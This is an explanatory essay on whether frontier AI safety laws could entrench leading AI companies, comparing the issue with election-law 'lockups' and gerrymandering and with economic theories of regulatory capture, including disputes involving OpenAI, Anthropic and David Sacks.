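# Can AI safety rules be written so that current leaders cannot entrench themselves?

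## What would it mean for AI leaders to entrench themselves through safety rules?

AI safety rules are laws and official standards that require the companies building the most capable AI systems to reduce the risk of serious harm, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or evading human control. Lawmakers in the United States and Europe took up the subject in earnest in 2023. They depend on the companies for advice because the companies have much of the expertise. As a result, the incumbents, meaning the companies already in the lead, help write the rules under which others may compete with them. Entrenchment occurs when rules make an incumbent harder to displace than its own merits would.

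This problem is much older in politics. Sitting legislators draw electoral districts and decide how new parties get on the ballot, and election lawyers call rules that those in power use to shut out challengers a "lockup". Leading AI companies don't make laws, but some have asked for regulation, and their critics suspect they want it to keep out competitors.

### The rules and the companies

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current capability. One such company, OpenAI, keeps its leading models on servers it controls and sells access to them. The developer of an open-weight model instead publishes the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it turns an input into an output, so anyone can download and run it. The Chinese company DeepSeek released one such model, DeepSeek-R1, in January 2025. Newcomers can build on open-weight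 models without paying a leader for access, but safety regulators worry about these models because a developer cannot recall one once strangers have copies.

Licensing forbids an activity, such as training or releasing a model, until a public authority has approved it. For example, a company may sell a new drug only after proper testing. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) extend the comparison to AI and distinguish a licence to deploy a model widely from a licence to develop it at all. They consider the stricter licence to develop because thieves can steal a model before its release and companies use models internally long before the public sees them.

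A compute threshold is the amount of training computation, measured in FLOP (single arithmetic operations), above which legal duties apply. California's frontier AI law sets the threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP. An evaluation mandate requires that the government or a third party test or audit a model or a company's safety practices. Illinois has approved a bill requiring frontier developers to use outside evaluators, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws by CSIS, a Washington research institute.

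In December 2026 the leaders are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, whose Claude, GPT and Gemini models are the strongest available to the public. On safety, the White House deals with a wider group that also includes Meta, the chipmaker Nvidia, and SpaceX, which has an AI division (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

Few AI safety statutes exist. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act are disclosure laws. Illinois's S.B. 315 requires both disclosure and evaluation. The European Union's AI Act covers AI generally and requires evaluations of the most powerful models. Congress has passed none of the three main proposals before it. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the MONITOR Act as a licensing bill.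 The FRONTIER Act is an evaluation bill without binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, combines government testing with binding standards.

### Earned advantage, capture and entrenchment

A company can stay ahead for reasons that have nothing to do with law. In August 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI,’* (Kahn, 2026) cited a report that Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year, up from $47 billion in May, partly because of strong demand for its coding tools. If customers pay because the tools work better, rivals have no grievance against the rules. Such an earned advantage can be very large and last for years.

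Regulatory capture happens when an industry steers its regulator, or a rule, towards its own interests and away from the public's. The economist George Stigler argued that a small group with much at stake organises and lobbies steadily, while the public, with little at stake per person, does not, according to a summary in an essay on AI from the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets. Complex technology makes capture easier because officials who cannot judge a model themselves have to ask the people who built it, and those people may also recommend the rule they prefer.

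Regulatory capture does not always harm newcomers. If the whole industry persuades a legislature to drop an audit requirement for everyone, the public may be worse off, but the smallest developer is freed from the requirement along with the largest, and may benefit more.

Whether a safety rule entrenches AI leaders depends on what it requires. If, hypothetically, every developer had to pay $5 million a year for an audit, a company with revenue of $50 billion would spend 0.01% of it on the audit, while a startup with revenue of $20 million would spend 25%. The rule would have this effect even if nobody had bribed, lobbied or misled anyone, and the officials who wrote it may have thought only about safety. Anderljung and colleagues, a group of 24 authors that includes employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, also distinguish regulatory capture from this effect. They warn that regulators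 who lack expertise are open to capture, and add that even with enough expertise, regulation can increase the power of incumbents, which its designers should actively combat.

Sincere motives are therefore little protection against entrenchment. The economist Bruce Yandle illustrated this with Sunday liquor bans, which Baptists support on principle and bootleggers support because the bans bring them customers. The R Street Institute argues that the same happens in AI, where safety advocates supply the moral case, leading companies supply the lobbying, and the compliance costs fall hardest on small firms. Its essay also calls this outcome "capture", which is common usage but obscures the need for different remedies. Making regulators wait before they take industry jobs is a remedy for capture, but it doesn't help small firms that can't afford a flat audit fee. Those firms need a lower fee,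 which wouldn't address the problem of a regulator hoping for an industry job.

### Altman's proposal and the replies

The worry reached a wide public on 16 May 2023, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testified before a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee. Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses which rules they would make if they were king or queen for a day. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Oversight of AI* (2023), Altman wanted a new agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke the licence. He also wanted models to pass tests for dangerous capabilities before release, and independent experts to audit them. When Senator Jon Ossoff later asked how a law should define its scope, Altman said the easiest threshold would be an amount of compute, which would have to change as algorithms improved. He said a threshold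 based on what a model can do would be more accurate but harder to write.

Altman anticipated the objection. He said startups, researchers and open-source projects should keep their room to work, and warned that an agency could impose a burden that "a company like us could handle, but a smaller one couldn't". Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who also wanted an agency, called this danger regulatory capture. He described it as a kind of greenwashing, in which the government appears to act, little changes, and the paperwork keeps small players out. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, cautioned that rules can "enable the big guys to get bigger". The big companies disagreed about an agency, however, and Christina Montgomery of IBM at first told the senators that no new one was needed.

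Senator Cory Booker asked whether it was dangerous for so few companies to control the technology. Altman expected only a relatively small number of providers at the frontier. He saw dangers in that, but also benefits, because a regulator would have fewer companies to watch. This is a real safety argument for having few competitors, which someone with no stake in OpenAI could also make. It also gives a well-meaning regulator a reason to accept a closed market.

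BigDATAwire (2023) reported that reactions among AI experts were split between disdain and applause. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan were among the critics. In AI as Normal Technology's *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, they argued that governments could not enforce a licence for long, because the cost of reaching any given capability keeps falling. Training an image classifier to a fixed standard became 44 times cheaper between 2012 and 2019, and they put the cost of Falcon, then one of the most capable open models, at under $1 million. They also argued that licensing would leave state-of-the-art AI to a handful of companies. Thousands of applications would then share the same few models and the same security flaws, and the licence holders could dismiss critics as uninformed outsiders. They preferred that academics, companies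 and non-profit groups build and test advanced models in the open.

Those two arguments conflict, because a licence that governments cannot enforce will not keep many rivals out. Both could hold if universities and startups obey the law while bad actors ignore it, which is possible and would be the worst of both outcomes. The point about falling costs also applies to a fixed level of capability, whereas Altman's threshold was supposed to move. Neither point removes the worry about concentration, since the licence would only have to bind the companies most likely to become honest competitors.

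Support for licensing also came from campaign groups, not only from those who might profit. In *AI Licensing for a Better Future*, the Future of Life Institute and Encode Justice endorsed a tiered federal licensing regime similar to one that Blumenthal and Senator Josh Hawley had proposed. In Yandle's terms, these groups are Baptists. Their support is evidence of a serious safety case for licensing, but it doesn't show who would gain from the rule.

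### The charge against Anthropic

By 2025 the federal government had turned against regulation of this kind, and the accusation came from a White House official. On 14 October David Sacks, a venture capitalist serving as the White House "AI czar", wrote on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reports that he also held the company "principally responsible" for a frenzy of state regulation that he said was damaging startups. Sacks was responding to an essay in which Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, called AI "a real and mysterious creature", according to 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*. The underlying dispute was over policy, as Anthropic had opposed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws and backed SB 53 in California.

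Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied a week later in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025). He said that SB 53 exempts companies with annual gross revenue below $500 million and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of the exemption. He also said that the moratorium, which the Senate had rejected by 99 votes to 1, would have blocked state rules without replacing them with a federal one. He added that harming startups would make no sense because they were among Anthropic's most important customers.

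The exemption is good evidence. Anthropic's revenue was then about $7 billion a year, fourteen times the cut-off, so the company had backed a rule that applied to itself but not to the smallest companies. The remark about customers is weaker evidence, because Anthropic could welcome startups that pay to build products on Claude and still be glad of a rule that stopped startups from training rival models. But in his post, Sacks named no provision of any law that would stop startups from doing either.

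Anthropic's fear of being accused of stifling competition had already influenced which bill it supported. In KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*, Amodei praised SB 53 partly because it distinguishes large companies from small ones, and said Anthropic didn't want to stifle competition or be accused of it.

The dispute resumed in August 2026, when the investor Gavin Baker criticised Amodei on a podcast that Sacks co-hosts, and Sacks, who had by then left his White House post, repeated the charge of regulatory capture. Amodei replied on X that Anthropic tries to make proposals that slow the frontier companies and favour smaller ones, and that the effect of regulation "really depends on what the 'regulation' consists of". Sacks then warned against "a DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that issue driving licences, and predicted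 long queues of models waiting for approval while China pressed ahead. Kahn, who reports the exchange, largely agrees with Amodei and notes that restaurant chains in San Francisco cope with the health code more easily than family businesses do, yet the city has more than 3,000 places to eat. The comparison makes regulation look somewhat better than it should. Opening a restaurant costs very little next to training a frontier model, and losing a fourth company matters more in a field led by three than losing a few hundred restaurants to paperwork does in a city with thousands.

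### When the accusation protects the leaders

A leading company can also gain from weak rules or none, and it can oppose a rule it dislikes by claiming that the rule would entrench incumbents. This argument lets a very large company, or its investors, claim to speak for startups. The record since 2023 gives some reason for suspicion. CSIS found that the frontier laws that passed mostly mirror what the industry already did. It also found that California and New York both dropped a requirement for outside evaluation, New York after fierce opposition. OpenAI had asked for independent audits in 2023, but two years later The Decoder cited reports that OpenAI had tried to pressure supporters of SB 53 with legal threats.

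Opponents of safety laws can sincerely believe the entrenchment argument. The R Street Institute concludes from it that AI needs less public regulation and more "private ordering", meaning standards from industry bodies, insurers and competing certifiers, who would lose business if their assurances proved worthless. But AI leaders can influence private standards too, and a challenger shut out by one has no legislature to petition. The certifiers' reputations protect the public only if users can tell a sound assurance from an empty one, and R Street itself stresses that AI systems are hard for outsiders to understand.

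Informal arrangements raise the same difficulty. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) reports that on 3 December 2026 the chairs of the Trump administration's AI task force and the heads of AI companies agreed on deadlines under a non-binding accord. The companies are to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month, and Stan reports January dates for control standards. If later laws copy those standards, current leaders will have helped write the rules before any legislature voted on them.

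An exemption for small companies can help test objections made on their behalf. If SB 53 exempts developers with less than $500 million in revenue, people who oppose it for the sake of startups have to explain how it would still harm them. They might argue that investors will avoid a company that could one day cross the threshold, or that a large developer will stop publishing the open weights that small ones build on. These claims concern particular provisions, so legislators can check them against evidence and redraft the provisions if necessary. A general complaint that regulation always favours large companies doesn't identify a provision to change.

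## How does election law explain incumbents who write the rules of competition?

American judges usually leave a bad law alone, because voters who dislike it can replace the legislators who passed it. That reasoning fails when the law affects who can win elections. In his 1980 book *Democracy and Distrust*, the constitutional scholar John Hart Ely based his theory of when courts should overrule elected politicians on this exception. He thought judges should step in when officeholders block the channels of political change to keep themselves in power and their rivals out. He thought judges should also protect minorities whom a hostile majority disregards.

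Ely took both ideas from a footnote in *United States v. Carolene Products* (1938), where the Supreme Court suggested that judges might look harder at laws that interfere with the ordinary ways of getting bad laws repealed. His theory also made sense of some famous later cases. Tennessee's legislators had not redrawn their districts since 1901, despite decades of migration to the cities, so thinly populated rural districts elected most of the legislature. City voters could not vote the arrangement out because it made their votes count for less. In *Baker v. Carr* (1962) the Court ruled that judges could hear their complaint, and it soon required districts of equal population.

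Ely wanted judges to clear blocked political channels and guard against prejudice without relying on their own values. McLoughlin (2009), in *The Elysian Foundations of Election Law*, recounts that he failed. Someone has to decide which channels count as blocked, and Ely himself moved from removing plain blockages to improving how legislatures deliberate, which left judges no natural place to stop. McLoughlin finds that the part of the theory about channels lasted better than the part about prejudice, because people can measure at the ballot box how those in power harm those out of power. The Supreme Court never adopted the whole theory, but it became nearly orthodox among election lawyers.

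### From individual rights to competition

The law professors Samuel Issacharoff and Richard Pildes put Ely's idea in economic terms in "Politics as Markets" (1998). They compared parties to firms and voters to customers, and argued that politicians respond to citizens only if somebody else could take their jobs.

In election cases, judges normally weigh one person's right against the state's reason for the rule. In his 2000 talk *Oversight of Regulated Political Markets*, Issacharoff argued that focusing on either is misleading. When the Supreme Court reviewed Hawaii's ban on write-in votes, it weighed a voter's wish to write in Donald Duck against the state's concern about confusion, and upheld the ban. It did not ask whether the Democrats, who dominated Hawaii, were protecting themselves from challengers.

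Issacharoff and Pildes wanted courts to ask whether a rule makes the people in power harder to replace, and whether those same people wrote it. They did not regard every restriction as suspect. Issacharoff compared elections to baseball, which needs a fixed number of outs. Similarly, a ballot can't list everyone who wants to be on it. Every election rule limits choice somehow, so a court needs more than that limit as a reason to condemn a rule.

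Issacharoff and Pildes took the word "lockup" from contests for control of companies, as they recall in *Majoritarianism and Minoritarianism in the Law of Democracy* (2024). Suppose a company's shares trade at $40 and an outsider offers the shareholders $60. The directors expect the outsider to dismiss them, so they give a friendlier bidder the right to buy the company's best division cheaply. The outsider withdraws because the company would come without that division, and the shareholders never get to choose. Courts in Delaware, the legal home of many large American companies, normally trust directors' business judgement, but they examine takeover defences more closely because the directors' own jobs are at stake. Politicians who write election rules have the same conflict of interest.

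The comparison also suggests a remedy, which Rave (2013) proposed in *Politicians as Fiduciaries*. Courts would strictly examine any district map that legislators draw for themselves but defer when a neutral body has drawn it, which would give legislators a reason to hand the job over. Voters may need this help more than shareholders do, because shareholders who distrust the directors can sell their shares instead of having to move house. The harm to voters is harder to measure, though, because elections have no equivalent of the gap between $40 and $60, which shows roughly what the directors' defence cost the shareholders.

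In *Not by "Election Law" Alone*, Issacharoff and Pildes (1999) connected their approach to how companies and trade unions govern themselves, not to what these organizations lobby for.

Texas offers an example of incumbents writing the rules of competition. In the early twentieth century the Democratic candidate won almost every general election there, so the party's primary effectively decided who took office. In 1923 the legislature barred Black Texans from voting in it. The Supreme Court struck that law down in 1927, and Texas then left the decision to the party's executive committee. When the Court rejected this too, the party's state convention adopted the ban itself, and in 1935 the Court allowed it because it considered the party a private association. The Court reversed itself in *Smith v. Allwright* (1944). Nine years later it still had to deal with a white club in one Texas county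 that held an unofficial vote before the primary and whose choices regularly went on to win.

For much of that time, the judges focused on whether the state or a private body had excluded Black voters. This made little difference to competition, because the primary was the only real contest and whoever controlled it controlled the office. Issacharoff and Pildes argue that opening the contest lets a cohesive minority seek advantage through politics, with less need to ask courts for particular results. Once Black Texans could vote in the primary, for example, rival Democrats had a reason to seek their support. Analyzing competition explains well how the exclusion worked, but not why it was wrong. Texas shut people out because of their race, and competition between white candidates did not excuse that.

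Two parties that fight each other for every office can still create a lockup by agreeing to keep out a third, or to adopt rules that spare them both trouble. Issacharoff's example is the Federal Election Commission, which enforces federal campaign finance law. By arrangement, Republicans have picked three of its six members and Democrats the other three. A decision needs four votes, so the commission can act only when appointees of both parties agree. He suggested "Ineffectual by Design" as its motto. By the same reasoning, rivalry between two leading AI companies does not show that a rule they both support leaves room for a third.

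Issacharoff compared lockups to monopolies, which tend to last until something outside disrupts them. In politics, the disruption has to come from someone who doesn't owe their position to the existing rules, and few officials qualify. When Illinois had very unequal congressional districts, the state legislature was unlikely to correct them because its own districts had the same defect, and the state's elected judges answered to the same political powers. That left only the federal courts, which Issacharoff called unfortunate because the American Constitution contains little about how democracy should work.

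### Political cartels

In "Gerrymandering and Political Cartels" (2002), Issacharoff applied the idea of a shared lockup to district maps. Gerrymandering means drawing districts to favour particular parties or candidates. Usually one party does this to the other, and the losing party complains. But two parties can also draw the map together so that each has its own safe seats, as two supermarket chains might agree that one will stay out of the north and the other out of the south. Neither chain cheats the other, but shoppers pay more. Competition law forbids such deals between companies, and Issacharoff thought constitutional law should forbid them between parties.

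In a hypothetical state with ten districts of equal size, voters divide 50–50 between party A and party B. Under an "even" map, every district also divides 50–50. Under a "safe" map, A has 65% of the vote in five districts and 35% in the other five. If five voters in every hundred switch from B to A in every district, A gets 55% everywhere under the even map and wins all ten seats, up from an expected five or so. Under the safe map, A gets 70% in five districts and 40% in the other five, so it still wins five seats, and no seat would change hands unless the swing exceeded 15 points.

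| A's share of the state's vote | Seats for A, even map | Seats for A, safe map |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 0 | 5 |
| 50% | ten ties | 5 |
| 55% | 10 | 5 |
| 64% | 10 | 5 |
| 66% | 10 | 10 |

The safe map treats the two parties equally, but voters can hardly affect how many seats each gets. The even map also has a serious fault, because it can leave 45% of voters with no seats. When party A wins 55% of the vote, the safe map gives it five seats, which is closer to a proportional share than the ten it gets under the even map.

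Democrats controlled California's legislature in 2001, but experts classed that year's electoral map as a bipartisan gerrymander that protected nearly every seat, according to *The Constitution and Political Competition* (Pildes, 2006). Pildes cites a newspaper report in which Representative Loretta Sanchez said that 30 of the state's 32 Democratic members of Congress had each paid $20,000 to the consultant drawing the lines. "Twenty thousand is nothing to keep your seat," she said, adding that she spent $2 million on every campaign. In the 2002 congressional elections, no challenger in California got even 40% of the vote. In 2004, none of the 53 congressional seats and 100 state legislative seats on the ballot changed party.

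California is an imperfect match for the ten-district state because it leaned Democratic and no great swing tested its map in 2004. A better test came in 2006, when a strong national swing gave the Democrats control of the House of Representatives but they gained only one seat in California.

Other states had similar results. Challengers across the country beat only four sitting House members in 2002, and Frank, in *Help Wanted*, counts 17 of 435 House races in 2004 that were decided by nine points or less. Daniel Ortiz, a law professor whom Pildes quotes, estimated in 2004 that a national swing of five per cent, a "sea change" in most elections, would change very few House seats.

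Researchers disagree about how much redistricting contributed to the lack of close House races. Pildes points out that only one House race in eleven was close in 2002, compared with half of the races for governor and the Senate, which are statewide and so can't be gerrymandered. But voters had also become more loyal to their parties and more likely to live among people who voted as they did, and the rising cost of campaigns hurt challengers. Gary Jacobson, a leading analyst of congressional elections, at first called redistricting a major reason for the lack of close races but later concluded that party loyalty had contributed more. Pildes accepts that there were several causes but argues that only gerrymandering is easy to change and has little justification.

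The Supreme Court had already upheld a friendly division of seats in *Gaffney v. Cummings* (1973). Connecticut had used earlier election results to draw state legislative districts that would give Democrats and Republicans seats roughly in proportion to their votes. The Court said that judicial interest should be "at its lowest ebb" when a state tries to divide power fairly between the parties.

By that standard the safe map is nearly ideal, because each party in a 50–50 state gets five seats. The standard concerns the split between the parties when the map is drawn, whereas the cartel argument concerns whether voters can change that split later. Pildes tried to limit the precedent by noting that *Gaffney* was about a state legislature and the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. The states' power over congressional elections comes instead from the Elections Clause, which he reads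 as permission to regulate procedure but not to insulate members of Congress from competition. Other courts have continued to approve of protecting incumbents. *Incumbent Protection in Legislative Redistricting* (Wecht and Graham, 2023) cites decisions that call it a legitimate state interest, including one from North Carolina's supreme court in 2014.

According to the legal scholar Kang, Issacharoff argued that the Supreme Court should strike down any redistricting by elected officials. Judges could then rule on a map by checking who drew it, without having to decide how competitive it should be.

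### What critics of the theory argue

Richard Hasen, another election lawyer, replied to Issacharoff and Pildes in 1998 that two parties are better than one, but that three are much less clearly better than two. The political scientist Bruce Cain similarly objected that his discipline has no agreed measure of how much competition is enough.

Suppose another map of the ten-district state has A's share of the vote rising in steps of four points, from 32% in its worst district to 68% in its best. A five-point swing to A then moves one seat, so 55% of the vote wins six of the ten seats. This map is more responsive to voters than the safe one, and it leaves the losing party with more seats than the even one. Many people would prefer it, but a judge who imposed it would be trading responsiveness against fairness to the losing party, and the theory gives no rule for how much of one to give up for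 the other.

Hasen objected to the method and was not defending the two parties' privileges. In 1997 he had argued that the Supreme Court should not let states protect Democrats and Republicans from competition. Pildes (2014), in *Romanticizing Democracy, Political Fragmentation, and the Decline of American Government*, cites Hasen's 2003 book as a defence of the more traditional approach, in which judges protect individual rights and leave the structure of politics alone.

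In a reply to a critic, Pildes (2006) agreed that competition is only one democratic value, but compared insiders who manipulate the rules to firms that collude against their customers. Competition authorities can break up a price-fixing agreement without knowing how many firms the market should have, and a court could likewise condemn a deal to suppress competition without knowing how much competition is ideal. This is a good answer when there is evidence of a deal, and the payments in California are unusually clear evidence.

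Election law's explanation is weaker when incumbents mostly leave things as they are. Yablon (2022) reviewed redistricting in all fifty states and found that mapmakers commonly preserve the old districts as far as possible and put one incumbent in each new one. He calls this "gerrylaundering" because it protects incumbents without creating strangely shaped districts that would reveal it. Levinson and Sachs describe a broader difficulty in distinguishing entrenchment from ordinary democratic politics. For instance, a party that passes a popular pension scheme also becomes harder to remove, but nobody would call that a lockup. Issacharoff's rule about who draws the map removes the need to prove intent, but it would strike down good maps along with bad ones.

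Daniel Lowenstein, who taught election law in Los Angeles, doubted that judges should police the rules of political competition. He argued that the Supreme Court has no theory of politics and that the public should be thankful. People disagree about what elections are for, and political scientists disagree about how they work. A court that adopted one theory would entrench a disputed opinion in constitutional law, where voters could not easily remove it even if it proved wrong.

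Issacharoff answers Lowenstein's objection by noting that the Court already relies on assumptions about politics without examining them. When it upheld a Minnesota rule that hampered small parties, it accepted without evidence the state's claim that the rule prevented confusion and kept politics stable. McLoughlin recommends a more modest course, in which judges are most willing to intervene where evidence clearly shows a blockage. This meets the objection in cases like Tennessee's, where anyone could count the people in each district. It helps less when assessing the harm requires a forecast, such as how many candidates a new rule will discourage.

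Nathaniel Persily thought incumbents deserved less suspicion. Persily (2002), in *In Defense of Foxes Guarding Henhouses*, concluded from data on congressional elections that maps that protect incumbents do not entrench the legislature, whatever other harm they do. He also saw benefits in these maps. Legislators who stay in office learn how to write laws and what their districts need, and they bring some stability to a legislature. Safe seats also leave fewer people with a representative they voted against. In the ten-district state, 35% of voters have such a representative under the safe map, and about half do under the even one. Persily also thought nonpartisan redistricting would be nearly impossible to establish, even if it were desirable.

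Against this, Pildes cites research showing that competitive elections attract stronger challengers and raise turnout, and he compares a party that dominates its district to a lazy monopolist. Voters can also judge the value of experience themselves when they decide whether to keep a legislator, so it is a weak reason to make that decision for them. Persily's point about nonpartisan redistricting is harder to dismiss, because taking redistricting away from politicians achieves little if nobody neutral can do it. The record of redistricting commissions is the obvious place to check whether anyone can.

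Schleicher (2004), in *“Politics as Markets” Reconsidered*, accepted the comparison with markets, which others questioned, but argued that Issacharoff and Pildes chose the wrong kind of market. In most American elections, the candidate with the most votes in a district wins and everyone else gets nothing. Supporters of a small party therefore fear wasting their votes, and donors and ambitious politicians abandon a party that never wins. These pressures, which the political scientist Maurice Duverger described, tend to leave two main parties even when no law protects them.

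Schleicher compares the two-party system to a natural monopoly, such as an electricity network, where one firm can serve everyone at lower cost than several could. Regulators let the monopolist keep its position, but they stop it from overcharging and open related markets to competition. Similarly, he argues, courts can let states favour a two-party system as long as they make sure challengers can get on the parties' primary ballots. He thinks the Supreme Court's decisions already follow most of this model.

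This correction is useful because it means that having few competitors is not in itself evidence of a lockup. It is also open to abuse, since any incumbent would want its market treated as a natural monopoly. Schleicher's argument depends on the two main parties having some reason to fear replacement, and he accepts that a law allowing only two parties would undermine it.

### The theory in 2025 and 2026

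In 1998, Issacharoff and Pildes worried about majority parties and sitting politicians entrenching themselves. By 2024 they worried as much about minorities entrenching themselves inside a party, because a faction with intense support can win a primary when several other candidates split the vote. They also said they had become more sceptical of what democratic competition produces, having once looked mainly at whether it was open. Their concern about factions is a problem for Schleicher, who relied on primaries to keep the parties honest. Pildes had already argued in 2014 that party leaders needed more power over their members for government to function.

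The parties have also become less like a cartel, at least in public. *The Endless Election Law War* (Marisam 2025) describes constant conflict over election rules since the 2000 presidential election, even though studies find that the disputed laws bring little or no partisan advantage. The parties lose little by fighting and benefit politically, neither wants to stop first, and neither can credibly promise to keep a truce. A fierce dispute over a rule is therefore poor evidence that the rule decides who wins. The parties can also fight over voter identification while both prefer safe seats, and the conflict has not put many incumbents out of office. Wecht and Graham report that 95% of state legislators won re-election in 2020, and that the rate for the House of Representatives very rarely falls below 90%.

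Scholars have lost more confidence in the courts than in the diagnosis that incumbents write election rules to protect themselves. The Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that federal judges cannot hear complaints about partisan gerrymandering. Hasen's 2025 survey of the field, *The Potential Pro-Voter Transformation of U.S. Election Law*, lists voting rights, minor parties and gerrymandering under "stagnation". He also described election law as in "a funk".

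Charles, Fuentes-Rohwer and Peale (2026), in *Reconstructing (The Law of) Democracy* (*Georgetown Law Journal*), trace the trouble to a change in politics. They argue that courts supervised elections more or less successfully in the later twentieth century because the two parties resembled each other and shared a basic idea of democracy. Now each party accuses the other of threatening democracy. One of their cases is *Trump v. Anderson* (2024), which arose after Colorado's supreme court ordered Donald Trump off the state's primary ballot under a constitutional ban on insurrectionists holding office. Supporters thought the order protected democracy from someone who had tried to overturn an election, and opponents thought it took the choice away from voters. Ely's question about the ins and the outs does not settle such a case, because the two sides disagree about which of them is blocking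 the channels of political change.

Charles and colleagues conclude that courts can help temporarily but that lasting repair requires political and constitutional reform, and they criticize their own field for fixating on the Supreme Court. They may well be right about the courts, but most of the reforms would need the votes of elected politicians. Issacharoff and Pildes turned to judges because such politicians had little reason to change rules that kept them in office.

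## Does the theory fit companies, which lobby for rules but do not enact them?

Issacharoff and Pildes distrusted election rules because the people who wrote them stood to gain. A majority party can pass its own election law, but OpenAI and Anthropic need legislators or officials to enact any AI rule they want, and those people will keep their jobs whichever company leads the industry. The argument therefore applies to AI companies only as far as the companies can influence the people who write the rules.

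### How an industry gets the rules it wants

George Stigler's 1971 article "The Theory of Economic Regulation" explains how private firms obtain public rules. In Stigler's account, only the state can compel people, and it can use that power to keep newcomers out of a trade, restrict a substitute product or fix prices. He expected any industry with enough political strength to seek such help. He held that regulation is usually "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit", a line that *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes in its discussion of AI.

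In one test, Stigler examined the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Heavy trucks damaged roads, so the limits had a legitimate purpose, but railways also wanted them because trucks were taking their freight. Stigler found looser limits where the roads were better, as you would expect if the limits were meant to protect roads. He also found looser limits where farmers owned more trucks, and where trains mostly carried goods over distances too long for trucks to compete. Both road quality and lobbying seem to have influenced the limits.

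Such rules still need public support, which Bruce Yandle's Baptists supply. Their alliance with the bootleggers can also affect which version of a rule passes, because campaigners care mainly about how strict it is, while companies also care how it works. In 1977, for example, Congress required new coal-fired power stations to remove a fixed percentage of the sulphur from their emissions. Otherwise, they could have cut emissions by burning low-sulphur coal from the western states. Environmental groups wanted a strict rule, and eastern producers of high-sulphur coal wanted one that took away western coal's advantage.

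The R Street Institute adds that leading AI companies have already paid the fixed cost of organising politically, while entrepreneurs who have not yet entered the market have nobody to lobby for them. Political parties that have not yet formed have the same problem, since they cannot object to the rules for getting on the ballot.

### Where leading companies resemble incumbents

Lobbying mostly happens in private, so researchers have to ask people who see it. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues conducted 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with congressional staff, academics and experts from think tanks and a foundation. They did not approach anyone who then worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. They chose people for their expertise and partly through personal contacts, so the sample isn't random.

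A former congressional staffer said in an interview that companies prefer to argue about technical details, and compared this to disputing strategy with the military, which knows all the statistics and can always produce more. Companies also control much of what outsiders can learn. One interviewee noted that OpenAI had disclosed less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models. Election officials have an easier task in this respect, because they can count a new party's signatures without the governing party's help.

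Companies also supply drafts and templates. R Street Institute's *The political economy of artificial intelligence* even calls incumbents frequent authors of AI regulation. Several of Wei and colleagues' interviewees worried about a less direct route, in which companies publish their own safety policies and legislators then treat these as the natural starting point for a law. The former staffer thought a large company might want the law to require what it already did, because it would then have little more to spend while its competitors would have to catch up. CSIS found that the frontier laws mostly mirror existing industry practice, which fits this account, although a legislature might also copy a practice because it works.

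Companies come closest to enacting rules when they sit on the committees that write technical standards. If a law treats any developer that follows a standard as compliant, the committee has in effect written part of the law. Wei and colleagues' interviewees said that industry has more people and money for this work than other groups, and one suspected some companies of deliberately slowing it down. When Texas let a political party, a private organization, set the rules for its own primary, Black voters were excluded just as they would have been if the legislature had written those rules.

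Leading companies also have a lot to lose. An expert at a think tank said that an agency's reading of one line of law could determine whether a company survives. The expert also expected companies to compete to hire whoever wrote the first AI rules. An official who hopes for such a job has a personal stake in the rule, which makes the comparison with self-interested legislators somewhat more apt.

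### What the lobbying has aimed at

Wei and colleagues showed their interviewees a table of ways industry might influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI. Agenda-setting, which means steering officials towards some problems and solutions and away from others, came up in 15 of the 17 interviews. Direct advocacy came up in 13, influence through academic research in 10, and control of information in 9. The table may have prompted some answers, but it doesn't explain why interviewees chose these entries over others.

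Most interviewees feared that the outcome would be rules that were too weak, or no rules at all. Only three discussed the use of AI policy to affect competition, and two of them doubted that it mattered. One said that AI developers weren't trying to build regulatory barriers around their products because they had yet to commercialise them successfully. Anthropic's revenue since then shows that this reason no longer holds. The other thought regulatory barriers were irrelevant when a training run costs a billion dollars. This argument is stronger, because a company that can raise that much can probably also pay for lawyers, but it doesn't cover a company that gets close to the frontier cheaply.

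Most of the interviewees did not believe that industry had already captured American AI policy. In early 2024, no American regulator was yet enforcing rules for general-purpose AI, so there was little to capture. Wei and colleagues also count industry influence as capture only if the result harms the public interest. Their interviewees named 14 different goals for AI regulation, so they would often disagree about whether a given result was harmful.

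Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) made a larger and more recent count from news coverage in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*. They listed 27 "mechanisms" of capture in five categories, including lobbying, bribery, retaliation against whistleblowers and sponsorship of research, and found 249 instances in 100 news articles. Their colleagues had picked out 25 of the articles as relevant to capture. The other 75 were Reuters reports published around three international AI summits between late 2023 and early 2025. The researchers sampled these from the 181 reports left after they filtered more than 24,000 search results for Reuters articles with relevant words in their titles.

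The choice of articles strongly affected the result. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the hand-picked articles but only 3% of the Reuters reports. Two people read each article and at first recorded exactly the same mechanisms in only 21 of the 100. In 35 articles they had no mechanism in common. They settled the differences by discussion, which corrects oversights, but so much initial disagreement suggests that the categories are hard to apply.

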